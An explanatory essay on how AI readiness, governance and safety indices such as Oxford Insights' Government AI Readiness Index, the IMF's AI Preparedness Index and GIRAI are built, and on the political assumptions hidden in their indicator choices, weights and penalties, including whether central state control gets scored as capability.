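# Hidden Political Assumptions in AI Readiness, Safety and Governance Indices

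## What AI indices are and how they are built

An AI index ranks countries or companies by how well they do at something connected with artificial intelligence, such as building, using or governing it, or keeping it safe. Most are composite indices, which combine many measurements into one score. Consultancies, universities, news companies, international bodies and campaign groups all publish them, and their rankings of the same country can differ sharply. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025), who compile the Government AI Readiness Index for the British consultancy Oxford Insights, placed China 8th of 195 countries. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) placed China 42nd of 135 in *Global Index on Responsible AI* (GIRAI), which scores AI governance from a human rights standpoint.

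Most of the gap between China's ranks in GIRAI and the Oxford table must come from what the two teams chose to measure and what evidence they accepted. The length of the lists cannot explain it, since GIRAI ranks fewer countries. GIRAI's scaling and weighting do not explain it either. Auditors recalculated every country's rank in fifteen ways, using five methods of putting the data on a common scale, each with three sets of weights. After they dropped each country's best and worst results, China's rank ranged from 40th to 72nd.

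### The main indices

Oxford Insights measures government readiness. Since 2025 it has assessed how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", using 69 indicators. An indicator is one measured item, such as whether a country has a national AI strategy.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index assesses economies on digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and legal frameworks, according to Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, a catalogue of nine such projects.

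Other publishers try to measure national AI strength. Stanford University's vibrancy tool tracks indicators such as research papers, patents, private investment and notable models. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) ranks the United States first and China second on 2023 data. The Global AI Index from Tortoise Media, a British news company, covers implementation, innovation and investment.

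GIRAI and the AI and Democratic Values Index are both indices of governance and rights. For the latter, researchers at the Center for AI and Digital Policy answer twelve questions about each country and give 1 point for a yes, half a point for a partial yes and nothing for a no. The AGILE Index, from a research team in Beijing, compares AI governance across countries at different income levels. In February the OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich economies, published an index that combines national AI capabilities with progress in carrying out its own recommendation on AI.

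Scorecards grade companies using a panel or a checklist. The best-known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade in the July edition.

| Index | Publisher | Coverage | Indicators | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights | 195 countries | 69 | 2025, corrected January 2026 |
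| AI Preparedness Index | IMF | 174 countries | 28 | 2024 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | 36 countries | 42 | November 2024 |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 83 countries | 122 | 2024 |
| GIRAI | Global Center on AI Governance | 135 countries | 38 | 2026 |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy | 80 countries | 12 | 2025 |
| AGILE Index | Research team in Beijing | 40 countries | 43 | 2025 |
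| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 | July 2026 |

### From a question to a rank

Builders of country indices follow much the same steps. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Centre treats it as the reference work in the field.

An index's construct is what its makers set out to measure, as distinct from the data they use to represent it. The OECD advises builders to decide what is desirable to measure before asking which data exist. GIRAI's construct is responsible AI, and Adeleke and colleagues state the "overarching assumption" behind it, that everyone who designs, deploys or governs AI must keep to established human rights frameworks. Iida and colleagues call their framework, a list of what governments should think about, "normative",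 though they try to leave open how each government goes about it. Values matter most at this stage because every later step depends on how the construct is defined.

Redefining what an index measures can also change countries' ranks. Oxford Insights used to ask how ready a government was to use AI in public services. For 2025 it widened the question and increased its indicators from about 40 to 69, and China rose from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese strength. Some of it may reflect the wider question, but the published ranks are not enough to separate the two effects. Adeleke and colleagues also rebuilt their index between editions, so they do not compare overall scores across them.

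**Choosing indicators.** The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* says that defining the concept and choosing the indicators may take up to two-thirds of the whole project. The choices can be contentious, and a trade unionist and a free-market economist would pick different labour indicators. The IMF includes the flexibility of wage-setting, meaning whether individual firms or central bargaining determine pay, alongside social protection and retraining. GIRAI includes a measure of whether a country effectively guarantees fundamental labour rights.

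Adjusting for country size raises a similar problem. Singapore ranks much higher in Stanford's index when Fattorini and colleagues measure per head of population. The OECD recommends adjusting for size so that small and large countries can be compared fairly, which makes sense if the index is meant to measure how well a country does with what it has. Someone who wants to know which states can shape the technology would need the totals.

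GIRAI's builders took 15 indicators from outside datasets, such as the World Bank's measure of the rule of law. For the other 23, researchers in a network of more than 160 people searched each country for laws, government programmes and civil society projects, and scored what they found. A binding law earns more points than a guideline, so even the "raw" data reflect a view of what good governance looks like.

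No dataset covers every country. When a figure is missing, GIRAI's team looks for an older one from the same source. If there is none, it uses the average of countries in the same region and income group. Index builders call this imputation, and most methods for it assume that the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. The OECD points out that no statistical test can detect when a figure is missing because of what it would show. This is a concern when governments keep their use of AI secret.

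**Normalising.** Household internet access comes as a percentage and patents come as a count, so builders put everything on one scale, usually 0 to 100. The common method is min-max:

score = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

If the lowest country in the sample has 20% of households online and the highest has 80%, a country with 50% scores (50 − 20) / (80 − 20) × 100 = 50. For items where more is worse, builders subtract the result from 100. Deciding whether more of an item is worse is sometimes a value choice.

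Scores also depend on how an index sets the ends of its scale. When the ends come from the best and worst countries in the sample, a country's score can fall because another country improved, and one extreme case can become the benchmark for everyone. For its policy indicators, GIRAI fixes the ends in advance at 0 and 22 points, so 11 points always gives a score of 50. Fixing the ends means that countries are judged against a standard someone has set rather than against each other.

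**Weighting.** Builders usually average indicators into groups, called pillars, and then combine the pillars. A weight is the share of the final score that a pillar or indicator controls:

score = (weight₁ × pillar₁) + (weight₂ × pillar₂) + …, where the weights add up to 1

A country's GIRAI score is a weighted average of three pillar scores, with weights of 0.6 for government AI policy, 0.1 for civil society engagement and 0.3 for enabling conditions such as the rule of law. A country with pillar scores of 50, 20 and 70 gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 70 = 53.

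Index builders set weights in different ways. GIRAI's core team divided 100 points among the pillars for the first edition, and the current weights are adapted from that result. Fattorini and colleagues consulted a panel of experts, and they let users of the Stanford tool substitute their own weights. The IMF takes a simple average of its four dimensions. The OECD lists political dispute over indicators and weights among the drawbacks of composite indices, and different weights can reorder countries, especially in the middle of a ranking.

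Combining items by adding up their weighted scores allows compensation, meaning that a high score on one item can make up for a low score on another. The European Commission asks index builders to decide whether they want this. GIRAI's team allows it within the main score, then penalizes governments that have deployed AI systems it classes as an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. One documented case lowers the score by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%. A country scoring 53 would drop to about 50.9 with one case. The penalty applies to 35 of the 135 countries.

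The OECD describes a dispute over whether to combine indicators into a single figure. Some statisticians, the "non-aggregators", would publish a good set of indicators and stop there, because they regard any set of weights as arbitrary. Their opponents hold that a single figure can capture something real and that it gets the attention of the press and ministers.

Ranking countries by score is easy but loses information, since the list doesn't show whether two consecutive countries are a tenth of a point or ten points apart. The European Commission recommends publishing ranks together with intervals, as GIRAI's team does.

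The Future of Life Institute replaces much of this sequence with human judgement. Seven reviewers read the evidence on each company, decide how much each piece counts, and give the company a letter grade in each of six domains. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0, and the final score is the average across reviewers. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders cannot recalculate a score with different weights, as they can with the Stanford tool.

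### Political assumptions and hidden ones

The OECD states that its handbook does not cover specific theoretical frameworks, which it leaves to the judgement of peers. A team can therefore follow every technical recommendation and still base its index on a contested idea of good government. Statistical audits have the same limit. GIRAI's auditors produced 47 versions of the ranking by varying the scaling, weights and aggregation method, but all 47 rest on the same human rights construct.

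A *political assumption* is a choice in an index that takes a side on how power, rights or benefits should be distributed, where informed people disagree. For example, GIRAI gives government policy six times the weight of civil society, partly because of what Adeleke and colleagues call their "core assumption" that government policy and regulation is the main driver of responsible AI, with civil society in a supporting role. They also give the technical reason that the civil society data are harder to compare across countries. A reader who trusts courts, unions and journalists more than ministries would want a different split even if the data were perfect. Many other choices in an index, such as which of two good measures of broadband speed to use, are not political in this sense.

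A *hidden assumption* is one that changes the score but that the makers do not state and defend where a reader of the ranking would see it, whether or not they meant to conceal it. For example, Puerta Pereira reports that the 2024 Oxford index gave equal weight to all indicators, dimensions and pillars, but some dimensions contained more indicators than others. The national AI strategy was the only indicator in its dimension, which was one of four in its pillar, which was one of three pillars, so it controlled 1/12 of the total score, or about 8.3%. Accountability shared its dimension with four other indicators and controlled 1/60, or about 1.7%. Readers told that the weights were equal would not expect a published strategy to count five times as much as accountability.

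GIRAI is a borderline case. The weights are in the main text of its method paper and the reasoning is in a technical annex, so anyone who looks can find the team's assumption, but the league table shows neither the weights nor the reasoning.

Rankings can also be wrong or unreliable for nonpolitical reasons, such as factual error. In December 2025 Oxford Insights released scores that it later replaced as incorrect. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) used that release to report the Philippines at 49th and China at 6th. The corrected version ranks them 43rd and 8th. The correction fixed this error, but no such correction could determine how much a civil society pillar should count.

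Statistical noise is random variation in the measurements. The IMF's index, for example, draws partly on surveys of perceptions. Another sample of respondents, picked in the same way, would give slightly different answers, and two countries with adjacent ranks might swap places. Larger samples reduce this noise.

Missing data are harder to separate from politics. Palestine lacks 8 of GIRAI's 15 outside indicators and Antigua and Barbuda lacks 5, and both move ten or more places when the auditors leave out the imputed values. Those gaps reflect a shortage of statistics, but a gap can also come from secrecy. Iida and colleagues say that limited transparency about government projects probably makes China's score too low. Filling such a gap with an estimate gives a secretive government the benefit of the doubt, while entering a zero treats secrecy as a failure of governance, so either choice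 makes a political assumption.

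## What "ready" is taken to mean

Publishers of AI indices use "readiness", "preparedness" and "capacity" loosely for four different abilities: adopting AI, absorbing the disruption it causes, building it, and governing it. A country can do well on one and badly on another. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, imagines a nation with excellent digital infrastructure and tech-savvy officials but a rigid labour market and weak social protection. It could adopt AI immediately but would struggle to absorb the disruption.

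### Four abilities behind one word

The question Oxford Insights asked about AI in public services until its 2024 edition was about adoption. It assumed a good future in which a competent administration uses AI to serve people better and more use means more benefit. Someone who wants the state to keep algorithms out of decisions on welfare claims would count restraint as a success, but the index gave no points for it.

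The score covered more than the question it was meant to answer. In Puerta Pereira's list of the 2024 indicators, only one of the three pillars covered government. The other two covered the technology sector, and data and infrastructure, so two thirds of a country's total came from measures such as supercomputers, 5G and the number of "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars), whether or not those companies worked on AI.

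The IMF is more concerned with whether countries can absorb the shock of AI. Melina (2024) introduced the IMF's index in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* with a warning that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 24% in emerging ones. Levy Yeyati reads the index as a test of whether a society would withstand the disruption, with safety nets for workers and a way to appeal an algorithm's decision.

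The IMF's list of indicators, which Puerta Pereira reproduces, only partly fits that reading. It has no indicator for appeals, and social protection is one of eleven indicators in one of four dimensions. If the IMF weights the eleven equally, social protection makes up about 2.3% of the score (1/4 × 1/11). Flexible wage-setting, market-determined pay and labour mobility would each have the same weight. Another dimension gives credit for low tariffs and free movement of capital, using data from the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets. The list implies that a country copes with AI by letting people and money move quickly, with retraining and a safety net to help. Someone who thinks slower adjustment protects people better would score several of these indicators in the opposite direction.

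IMF staff do not always treat readiness as the ability to absorb a shock either. Jaumotte (2024), an IMF economist, listed "preparedness to adopt AI" among the topics of the research behind the index. In March 2024 the IMF corrected the research note, *Gen-AI* (2024), and renamed one indicator from "Overall governance" to "Government effectiveness". The new label is narrower, since a government can carry out its decisions effectively whatever they are.

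Stanford's vibrancy tool and Tortoise's Global AI Index measure strength in building AI. Research and the economy supply 23 of Stanford's 42 indicators. Even the tool's "responsible AI" pillar consists of six counts of papers submitted to conferences on the subject. Tortoise combines a country's total output, which it calls scale, with output relative to population or economy, which it calls intensity. Levy Yeyati says that Stanford's approach assumes academic publication leads to practical benefits, and that Tortoise's assumes venture capital produces the best kind of innovation. This is a little unfair to both, since an index can count models without assuming that they bring benefits, and the assumption enters when a minister takes first place to be the best position for a country.

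GIRAI, the AI and Democratic Values Index and the AGILE Index are about governing AI. The Center for AI and Digital Policy leaves patents, investment and employment out of its Democratic Values Index, so a country could rank first without building any AI. The Beijing team behind AGILE, by contrast, includes how developed a country's AI is as one of its four pillars. AGILE covered 14 countries in early 2024 and 40 in *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), which ranked China first with 70.1 points and the United States second with 69.9. GIRAI's first edition ranked China 32nd of 138. The AGILE team largely assesses whether a country has the means to govern AI, while GIRAI's team assesses whether it governs AI in a way that protects human rights.

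### How far the indices disagree

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, measured the disagreement. He began with five indices: Tortoise, Stanford, Oxford Insights, the IMF and Going Digital, the OECD's broad set of measures of digital transformation. He then added AGILE and GIRAI. For each pair he calculated the Pearson correlation:

r = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one set × standard deviation of the other)

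The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one index that the other accounts for.

Levy Yeyati first put all the scores on a common range of 0 to 100. This does not change the correlation r, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of r by the same factor. The indices' different scales therefore cannot explain the low correlations, though he lists them as a possible cause.

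The ten pairs among the first five indices had an average correlation of 0.47, a level at which one index accounts for about 22% of the variation in another. Across all 21 pairs among the seven indices, the average fell to 0.33, so the eleven added pairs must average only about 0.20.

The averages hide large differences between pairs of indices. Oxford Insights and the IMF correlate at 0.93, and Tortoise and Stanford at 0.88. Tortoise and the OECD correlate at 0.05, which is almost no relation. GIRAI and Stanford correlate at −0.44, so countries that score higher on one tend to score lower on the other.

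Levy Yeyati also compared ranks, and took the gap between each country's best and worst position:

| Index | Countries | United States | United Kingdom | China | Estonia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 83 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 10 |
| Stanford | 36 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| Oxford Insights | 183 | 1 | 5 | 23 | 21 | 45 |
| OECD Going Digital | 44 | 5 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 25 |
| IMF | 174 | 3 | 12 | 29 | 5 | 65 |
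| AGILE | 40 | 2 | 5 | 1 | not ranked | 34 |
| GIRAI, first edition | 138 | 5 | 4 | 32 | 6 | 25 |
| **Gap between best and worst** | | **4** | **12** | **31** | **30** | **61** |

The gaps are misleading on their own because the lists differ so much in length. China's gap of 31 places is close to Estonia's 30, but China is in the top quarter of all seven lists, while Estonia is 5th of 174 in the IMF's list and 32nd of 36 in Stanford's. India's lowest rank is 65th, in the IMF's list, but its weakest result relative to the list's length is 34th of 40, in AGILE.

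Sample size also affects the correlations. The Oxford and IMF lists run from the poorest countries to the richest, so measures connected with wealth tend to correlate. Levy Yeyati found that income per head, together with a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean, explains 39% of the variation in Oxford's scores and 43% in the IMF's, but only 3% in Stanford's. The editions also date from different years. He labels the Oxford data 2023, although China's 23rd place comes from the 2024 edition. Going Digital is not an AI index, so its near-zero correlation with Tortoise is weak evidence of whether experts agree on AI readiness. The OECD's AI index came out too late for his paper.

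Oxford Insights and the IMF set out to measure different abilities, but their scores are so highly correlated that they are almost interchangeable. This is partly because they share many inputs, including internet access, mobile subscriptions, online government services, research spending and government effectiveness. Two publishers that share an assumption about what a good state looks like will produce similar rankings, so their agreement is not evidence that the assumption is right.

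Low correlations may only show that publishers are asking different questions. A ranking of who builds the most AI need not match a ranking of who protects rights best. Levy Yeyati answers that the indices disagree even when they measure similar things. Scores for innovation and research, which six of the seven include, correlate at only 0.58 on average.

The tables in Levy Yeyati's appendix allow a finer comparison, which weakens his case somewhat. The correlations average about 0.64 for infrastructure and 0.36 for governance, but nearly all of the disagreement on governance is between AGILE and the other indices. Without AGILE, the governance average is also about 0.64. GIRAI's governance components correlate at between 0.71 and 0.79 with those of the Oxford and IMF indices. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that GIRAI as a whole barely correlates with the others, so his overall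 figures for GIRAI are somewhat suspect.

Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how each publisher mixes the four abilities. Choosing a mix is legitimate, but the choice becomes a hidden assumption when the publisher doesn't state it clearly and the headline describes a country only as more or less "ready for AI".

In March 2026 the Inter-American Development Bank published a peer-reviewed version, *Are We Ready for AI?*, with the same average correlations. Both versions cite five structural problems as causes. The working paper calls the fifth "political distortions", under which governments "invest for the index", while the reviewed version calls it "misalignment with systemic transformation".

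### Oxford Insights changes its question

Oxford Insights came closest to running an experiment when it changed its definition of readiness but kept the name of its index. Iida and colleagues give three reasons for widening the definition in 2025: people benefit from AI in other ways besides public services, governments also have to limit its harms and manage the transition to an economy that uses it, and the governments that consult the index want advice on all of this.

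Six pillars replaced the old three, and together they cover all four abilities. Public sector adoption is about using AI, and resilience is largely about absorbing its effects. The AI infrastructure pillar and the development and diffusion pillar are mostly about building AI, and governance is about governing it. The remaining pillar, policy capacity, covers a government's national vision, the resources it commits and its cooperation with other countries.

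Iida and colleagues publish six pillar scores for every country. Their commentary also gives overall scores for some, and eight of these, from the United States to Peru, show how the pillars combine. The following weights reproduce all eight totals to within 0.01 points:

| Pillar | Implied weight | China's score |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 78.36 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 74.67 |
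| Governance | 15% | 91.14 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 49.02 |
| Policy capacity | 10% | 92.50 |
| Resilience | 10% | 77.34 |

China ranks second to the United States on the two pillars about building, which make up half the total score. On public sector adoption, the pillar closest to the old question, more than 90 countries score higher, including Uganda and Bangladesh. Secrecy may be lowering China's score there. Still, a writer could use the same report to place China 2nd in the world or in the middle of the table, depending on which ability they call readiness. If all six pillars counted equally, China would rank 12th instead of 8th.

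The new framework does not by itself explain China's rise from 23rd to 8th, because the old one already drew two thirds of its score from technology, data and infrastructure, where China is strong. China also made progress in the meantime. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, has scored countries on AI innovation for seven years, and its latest edition covers 46 of them. Liu (2026) reported in *Global AI Innovation Index Report 2026 Released*, an article in Chinese, that the gap in scores between the United States and China shrank from 22.02 points for 2023 to 19.96 for 2024 and 17.95 for 2025.

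A state institute that scores its own country has an interest in the result, but this one put the United States well ahead, by 78.44 to 60.49, and its researchers said the gap in venture capital had widened. The institute also measures the building of AI rather than its adoption, so its figures are better evidence of a rise on some of Oxford's pillars than on others.

A gain of about two points a year can produce a jump of 15 places when scores are close. In the Oxford data that Levy Yeyati used, fewer than seven points separated the United Kingdom in 5th place from China in 23rd. Other countries made similar jumps in 2025. Spain rose from 31st to 13th, which suggests that the new framework changed rankings generally, although Spain had also launched a national AI safety regulator that year. To separate the effect of the new framework from China's own gains, Oxford Insights would need to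 score its 2024 data under the 2025 framework and see where China ranked.

The January 2026 correction raised China's score from the 75.55 points that Cruz reported in December to about 76.3, going by its pillar scores. China still fell from 6th to 8th because corrections moved other countries past it, including South Korea, which rose from 8th to 5th. Less than one point separates 4th place from 8th in the January table, so China's exact position within that group means little.

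Some changes further down the ranking were larger. Vietnam rose from 57th to 45th, and Taiwan fell from 26th to 31st. Kazakhstan, ranked 60th in Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking*, moved to 58th. Ukraine, whose Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated 40th place in *+14 spots in a year* (2025), moved to 41st.

Iida and colleagues do not explain the error in their footnote about it, but the figures for the Philippines suggest what happened. The weights above also reproduce the country's December total of 57.76, so the correction, at least for the Philippines, was to the data and not the formula. Its governance score rose from 70.84 to 83.34, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain in its total. Its scores for policy capacity and public sector adoption did not change, and the other three pillars rose by less than two points each. The January text still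 gives the country's rise as seven places, which was right when it ranked 49th. Its corrected rank of 43rd is a rise of thirteen from the same starting point.

Oxford Insights still listed the 2025 edition as its latest in late October 2026, and the January table is the one to use. The firm had made minor corrections before, issuing a new version of *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) two weeks after the first.

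### Proxies for a vague idea

In 2023 Arthur Holland Michel, writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, argued that readiness and capacity are ambiguous ideas that index makers can gauge only through inconsistent, indirect measures. Some indices count "AI players", and treat a leading research university and a tiny start-up as one player each. He also objected to the idea of an AI race, which several publishers encourage. In his view it favours scale over things that might help a country use AI for the common good, such as a free press, the rule of law and economic equality.

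His best-known target was the Oxford index, which he said ranked countries on just ten equally weighted indicators, so that having an AI strategy counted as much as the national rate of internet use. He seems to have counted dimensions rather than indicators, since the 2024 edition had 40 indicators in ten dimensions. The imbalance was also worse than he thought, at least by then, because a national strategy counted three times as much as household internet access. The strategy made up 1/12 of the score. Internet access was one of four indicators in one of three dimensions in one of three pillars, so it made up 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/36.

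Some of this has changed. GIRAI, whose first edition came out the year after his paper, draws on measures of the rule of law and civil society, which are close to what he wanted. Oxford Insights now includes rights, social institutions and national security in its idea of a good result. The OECD built its new index from measures specific to AI.

Other proxies remain in use. Holland Michel criticised Stanford's measure of AI skills because it relies on self-reported LinkedIn data, but relative AI skill penetration was still among the indicators when Puerta Pereira catalogued Stanford's tool in 2025. Puerta Pereira also found that Oxford Insights and the IMF often used broad indicators where specific ones would be better. The IMF's measures of AI preparedness include the number of fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the postal service.

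## Whether central control counts as capability

Oxford Insights and the IMF both count government effectiveness among their inputs, on the uncontroversial assumption that a state that can carry out its decisions should handle AI better than one that can't. But a government can also score well on such a measure because few people are able to block its decisions.

### Two kinds of state power

*The Autonomous Power of the State* (1984), by the sociologist Michael Mann, distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Mann's example is the queen in *Alice in Wonderland*, who orders beheadings on a whim. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. Taxing wages at source requires a lot of infrastructural power because officials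 have to know who works where and for how much.

A state can have plenty of one kind of power and little of the other, so Mann sorted states into four types:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval Europe) | Bureaucratic (modern Western democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (the Soviet Union) |

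State capacity is close to what Mann called infrastructural power. Central control overlaps with despotic power, but it also covers how officials divide authority among themselves. A national government that shares power with provinces and independent regulators has less central control than one that doesn't, even if neither is despotic.

Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, applied the distinction to measurement. In *What Is Governance?* (2013) he defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He left elections out of the definition so that he could ask whether democracy improves administration rather than assume the answer.

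Fukuyama also distrusted results, such as school test scores, as a measure of government quality, because they depend on much besides government. He preferred to measure a bureaucracy's capacity, meaning its resources and its officials' skills, and its autonomy from politicians. He thought autonomy could be too low, when politicians dictate every detail, or too high, when officials escape all control. So even someone who cares only about capacity has no reason to assume that more control from the top is better.

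### How a measure of capacity picks up control

One way to check an indicator is to imagine two governments with equally able officials, only one of which answers to a court that can halt its programmes. If that government scores lower, the indicator at least partly measures central control.

A national AI strategy mostly passes this test. Oxford Insights began counting the presence of a strategy in 2019, according to Apolitical's *Singapore and UK pull ahead in global AI ranking*, and by 2024 the indicator made up a twelfth of the total score. A court would not change a country's score on it. But the indicator favours countries where one office writes for the whole government. If the health, transport and finance regulators each had a good AI policy but nobody had written a national document, the country would get no points for those policies.

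Points for a lead agency are more doubtful. A country would earn them whether its lead agency coordinates other agencies or can overrule them, but a country with two independent regulators might not. GIRAI's researchers ask only whether a law or strategy provides for a body to implement it, and a country with several such bodies can meet that condition.

Speed of deployment is a poor measure of capability. Officials may deploy AI quickly because they are good at buying and running software, or because nobody else has to agree. A government that pauses for an impact assessment and a public consultation will look slower, however capable it is. An index builder could avoid this problem by counting only systems that had passed an independent audit, but most governments don't publish enough about their systems to make this possible. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible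 AI 2026*, found that only 18% of countries require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems.

Data links between ministries are the hardest case, because the same link can improve public services or help a government monitor citizens. Estonian government databases exchange records through X-Road, but each agency keeps its own data, and for many of their own records, people can check online which officials have viewed them. Another government could build an equally complete exchange with no access log and no limit on what the police may see. An indicator that measures only whether ministries share data would score both the same.

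### What GIRAI's weights assume

GIRAI shows how much such choices matter, because Adeleke and colleagues state their assumption that government action is the main driver of responsible AI and publish their calculations. In the first edition, government outweighed non-state actors by four to one (80% to 20%). Government policy now outweighs civil society by six to one, although the smaller pillar no longer includes universities and companies, only civil society organisations.

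The team gives civil society a low weight partly because it lacks good data, and it expects to raise the weight when it has better data. Its other reason, that civil society influences formal policy only indirectly, is political, and better data would not remove it.

Ethiopia and South Africa show what the weights do. Neither government has a documented misuse case, so the penalty doesn't affect the comparison.

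| | Government policy (60%) | Civil society (10%) | Enabling conditions (30%) | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 33.56 | 0.88 | 37.02 | 31.33 | 73 |
| South Africa | 10.81 | 43.73 | 62.72 | 29.68 | 77 |

Ethiopia's lead on policy is worth 13.7 points after weighting. South Africa's lead on civil society is much larger before weighting but adds only 4.3 points, and its lead on enabling conditions adds 7.7, so Ethiopia stays slightly ahead. Someone who thinks AI policy is only as good as the courts and campaigners around it would rank South Africa higher.

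An index can put government first without favouring a controlling government. GIRAI's 17 policy indicators include redress for people harmed by AI, human oversight, and public disclosure of the government's own algorithms. Governments therefore earn much of the 60% by writing rules that restrain themselves.

The indicator that comes closest to scoring central control as such is called "data sharing and access". It measures whether a country has a system for exchanging data, and the team scores it from 0 to 16:

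| Status of the exchange | Scope | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Across sectors | 14 to 16 |
| Working | One sector, or scope unknown | 10 to 12 |
| Planned or in pilot | Across sectors | 6 to 8 |
| Planned or in pilot | One sector, or scope unknown | 2 to 4 |
| None reported | | 0 |

Within each row, a country gains a point or two if civil society or private companies can take part as well as public bodies. A working exchange that crosses sectors always scores higher than one that doesn't, by four points when the participants are the same. The score doesn't depend on whether a warrant or an access log limits what officials can see, although a separate indicator covers data protection.

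Those four points have little effect on the final score. Data sharing is one of five enabling conditions in one of five dimensions, so it makes up 1.2% of the total (0.3 × 1/5 × 1/5). Four points out of 16 are therefore worth 0.3 of a point on the 100-point scale. That could still change the order of closely ranked countries, since only 0.4 of a point separates Indonesia in 53rd place from Ghana in 56th. The rule of law, by comparison, is one of two conditions in its dimension and makes up 3%.

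Less conspicuous rules in the policy pillar affect the score more. The team gives a framework (a law, strategy or guideline) one extra point if it applies across sectors and none if it covers a single sector. Each policy indicator is scored out of 22, so a country with only sector-specific rules would lose up to 1/22 of the policy pillar, or about 2.7 points of the final score. That is more than the whole data-sharing indicator is worth. There is a fair reason for the extra point, since a general law leaves fewer gaps, but it favours one broad rule over several specialised ones.

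Another rule works against central control. If a framework exempts defence and security agencies, the team multiplies the framework's score by 0.9. A government whose laws all contained this exemption but were otherwise perfect would lose about 4.4 points.

The team also gives no extra credit for independence. Researchers record up to three government initiatives for each framework and award two points per initiative, so a training workshop earns as much as an independent oversight body. Adams and colleagues found training courses and workshops in 70 countries and independent oversight bodies in only 28. They criticise governments for relying on workshops, so the scoring is inconsistent with their own argument.

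### A penalty with a ceiling

GIRAI's penalty for unacceptable government uses of AI covers categories such as mass biometric surveillance, AI-driven disinformation and AI weapons. More than half of the recorded cases involve mass biometric surveillance. The team takes the country's score from the three pillars and multiplies it by a number that depends on how many categories have a documented case:

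| Categories with a case | Multiplier | Result for a country on 60 | Cost of the latest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0 | |
| 1 | 0.96 | 57.6 | 2.4 points |
| 2 | 0.93 | 55.8 | 1.8 points |
| 3 | 0.91 | 54.6 | 1.2 points |
| 4 or more | 0.90 | 54.0 | 0.6 points |

Each additional kind of abuse lowers a country's score by less than the one before it, and a fifth would not lower it at all. The scale of an abuse does not affect the score, because researchers record at most one case per category. Face recognition in one city counts the same as face recognition across a country.

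The average of a country's five published dimension scores is its score before the penalty, and dividing its final score by that average gives the multiplier. Only the Netherlands and China received the maximum penalty. The Netherlands fell from 77.23 to 69.51 and from first place to fifth, while China fell from 48.42 to 43.58 and from 36th to 42nd. The Netherlands lost more points because the multiplier was applied to a higher score. Myanmar, with one category on record, lost half a point.

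Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the method "may not fully capture the scale or severity" of misuse, and that a government that commits serious violations may still score relatively well on everything else. They defend the method by saying that the index is meant to track commitments and progress and to encourage accountability.

The 10% ceiling itself seems to be a political choice. It limits the penalty for abuse to a tenth of whatever a government has earned by writing policies and having good institutions. A human rights lawyer might say that mass surveillance should disqualify a country from a high rank, whatever its other scores. Adeleke and colleagues share some of this intuition, since they added the penalty so that good performance elsewhere could not fully make up for misuse, but their method paper gives no reason for setting the ceiling at 10%.

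A much larger penalty would magnify the flaws in how the team counts cases. If the multiplier for four categories were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, China would fall to 88th and the Netherlands to 52nd, below Pakistan and Qatar. Few people think the Dutch and Chinese governments abuse AI to the same degree. The count also includes only cases that someone could document, and closed countries hide more. Heavier penalties would therefore need a measure of severity first. Until the team has one, a low ceiling limits the distortion from a crude count, a decent argument for the ceiling that the team doesn't make.

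### The argument for concentrated authority

Someone who thinks central control does make a country better prepared for AI could argue as follows:

1. Being prepared means being able to act quickly and consistently across the whole country.
2. AI affects every sector at once, so preparing for it requires many parts of government to act together.
3. When authority is divided, each body with a veto can delay action, and different bodies will write conflicting rules.
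4. Concentrating authority removes the vetoes and the conflicts.
5. So a country with concentrated authority is better prepared.

The premise about vetoes has good support. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that the status quo becomes harder to change as more actors have to agree to the change. Companies also complain, with reason, about having to follow different AI rules in each jurisdiction.

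The claim that concentration removes conflict is weaker, because concentrating power at the top doesn't by itself produce agreement lower down. Since the 1980s, scholars of Chinese politics have described rivalry between ministries and provinces under one-party rule, which they call "fragmented authoritarianism". Responsibility for AI is also shared among agencies, seven of which signed China's 2023 interim rules for generative AI.

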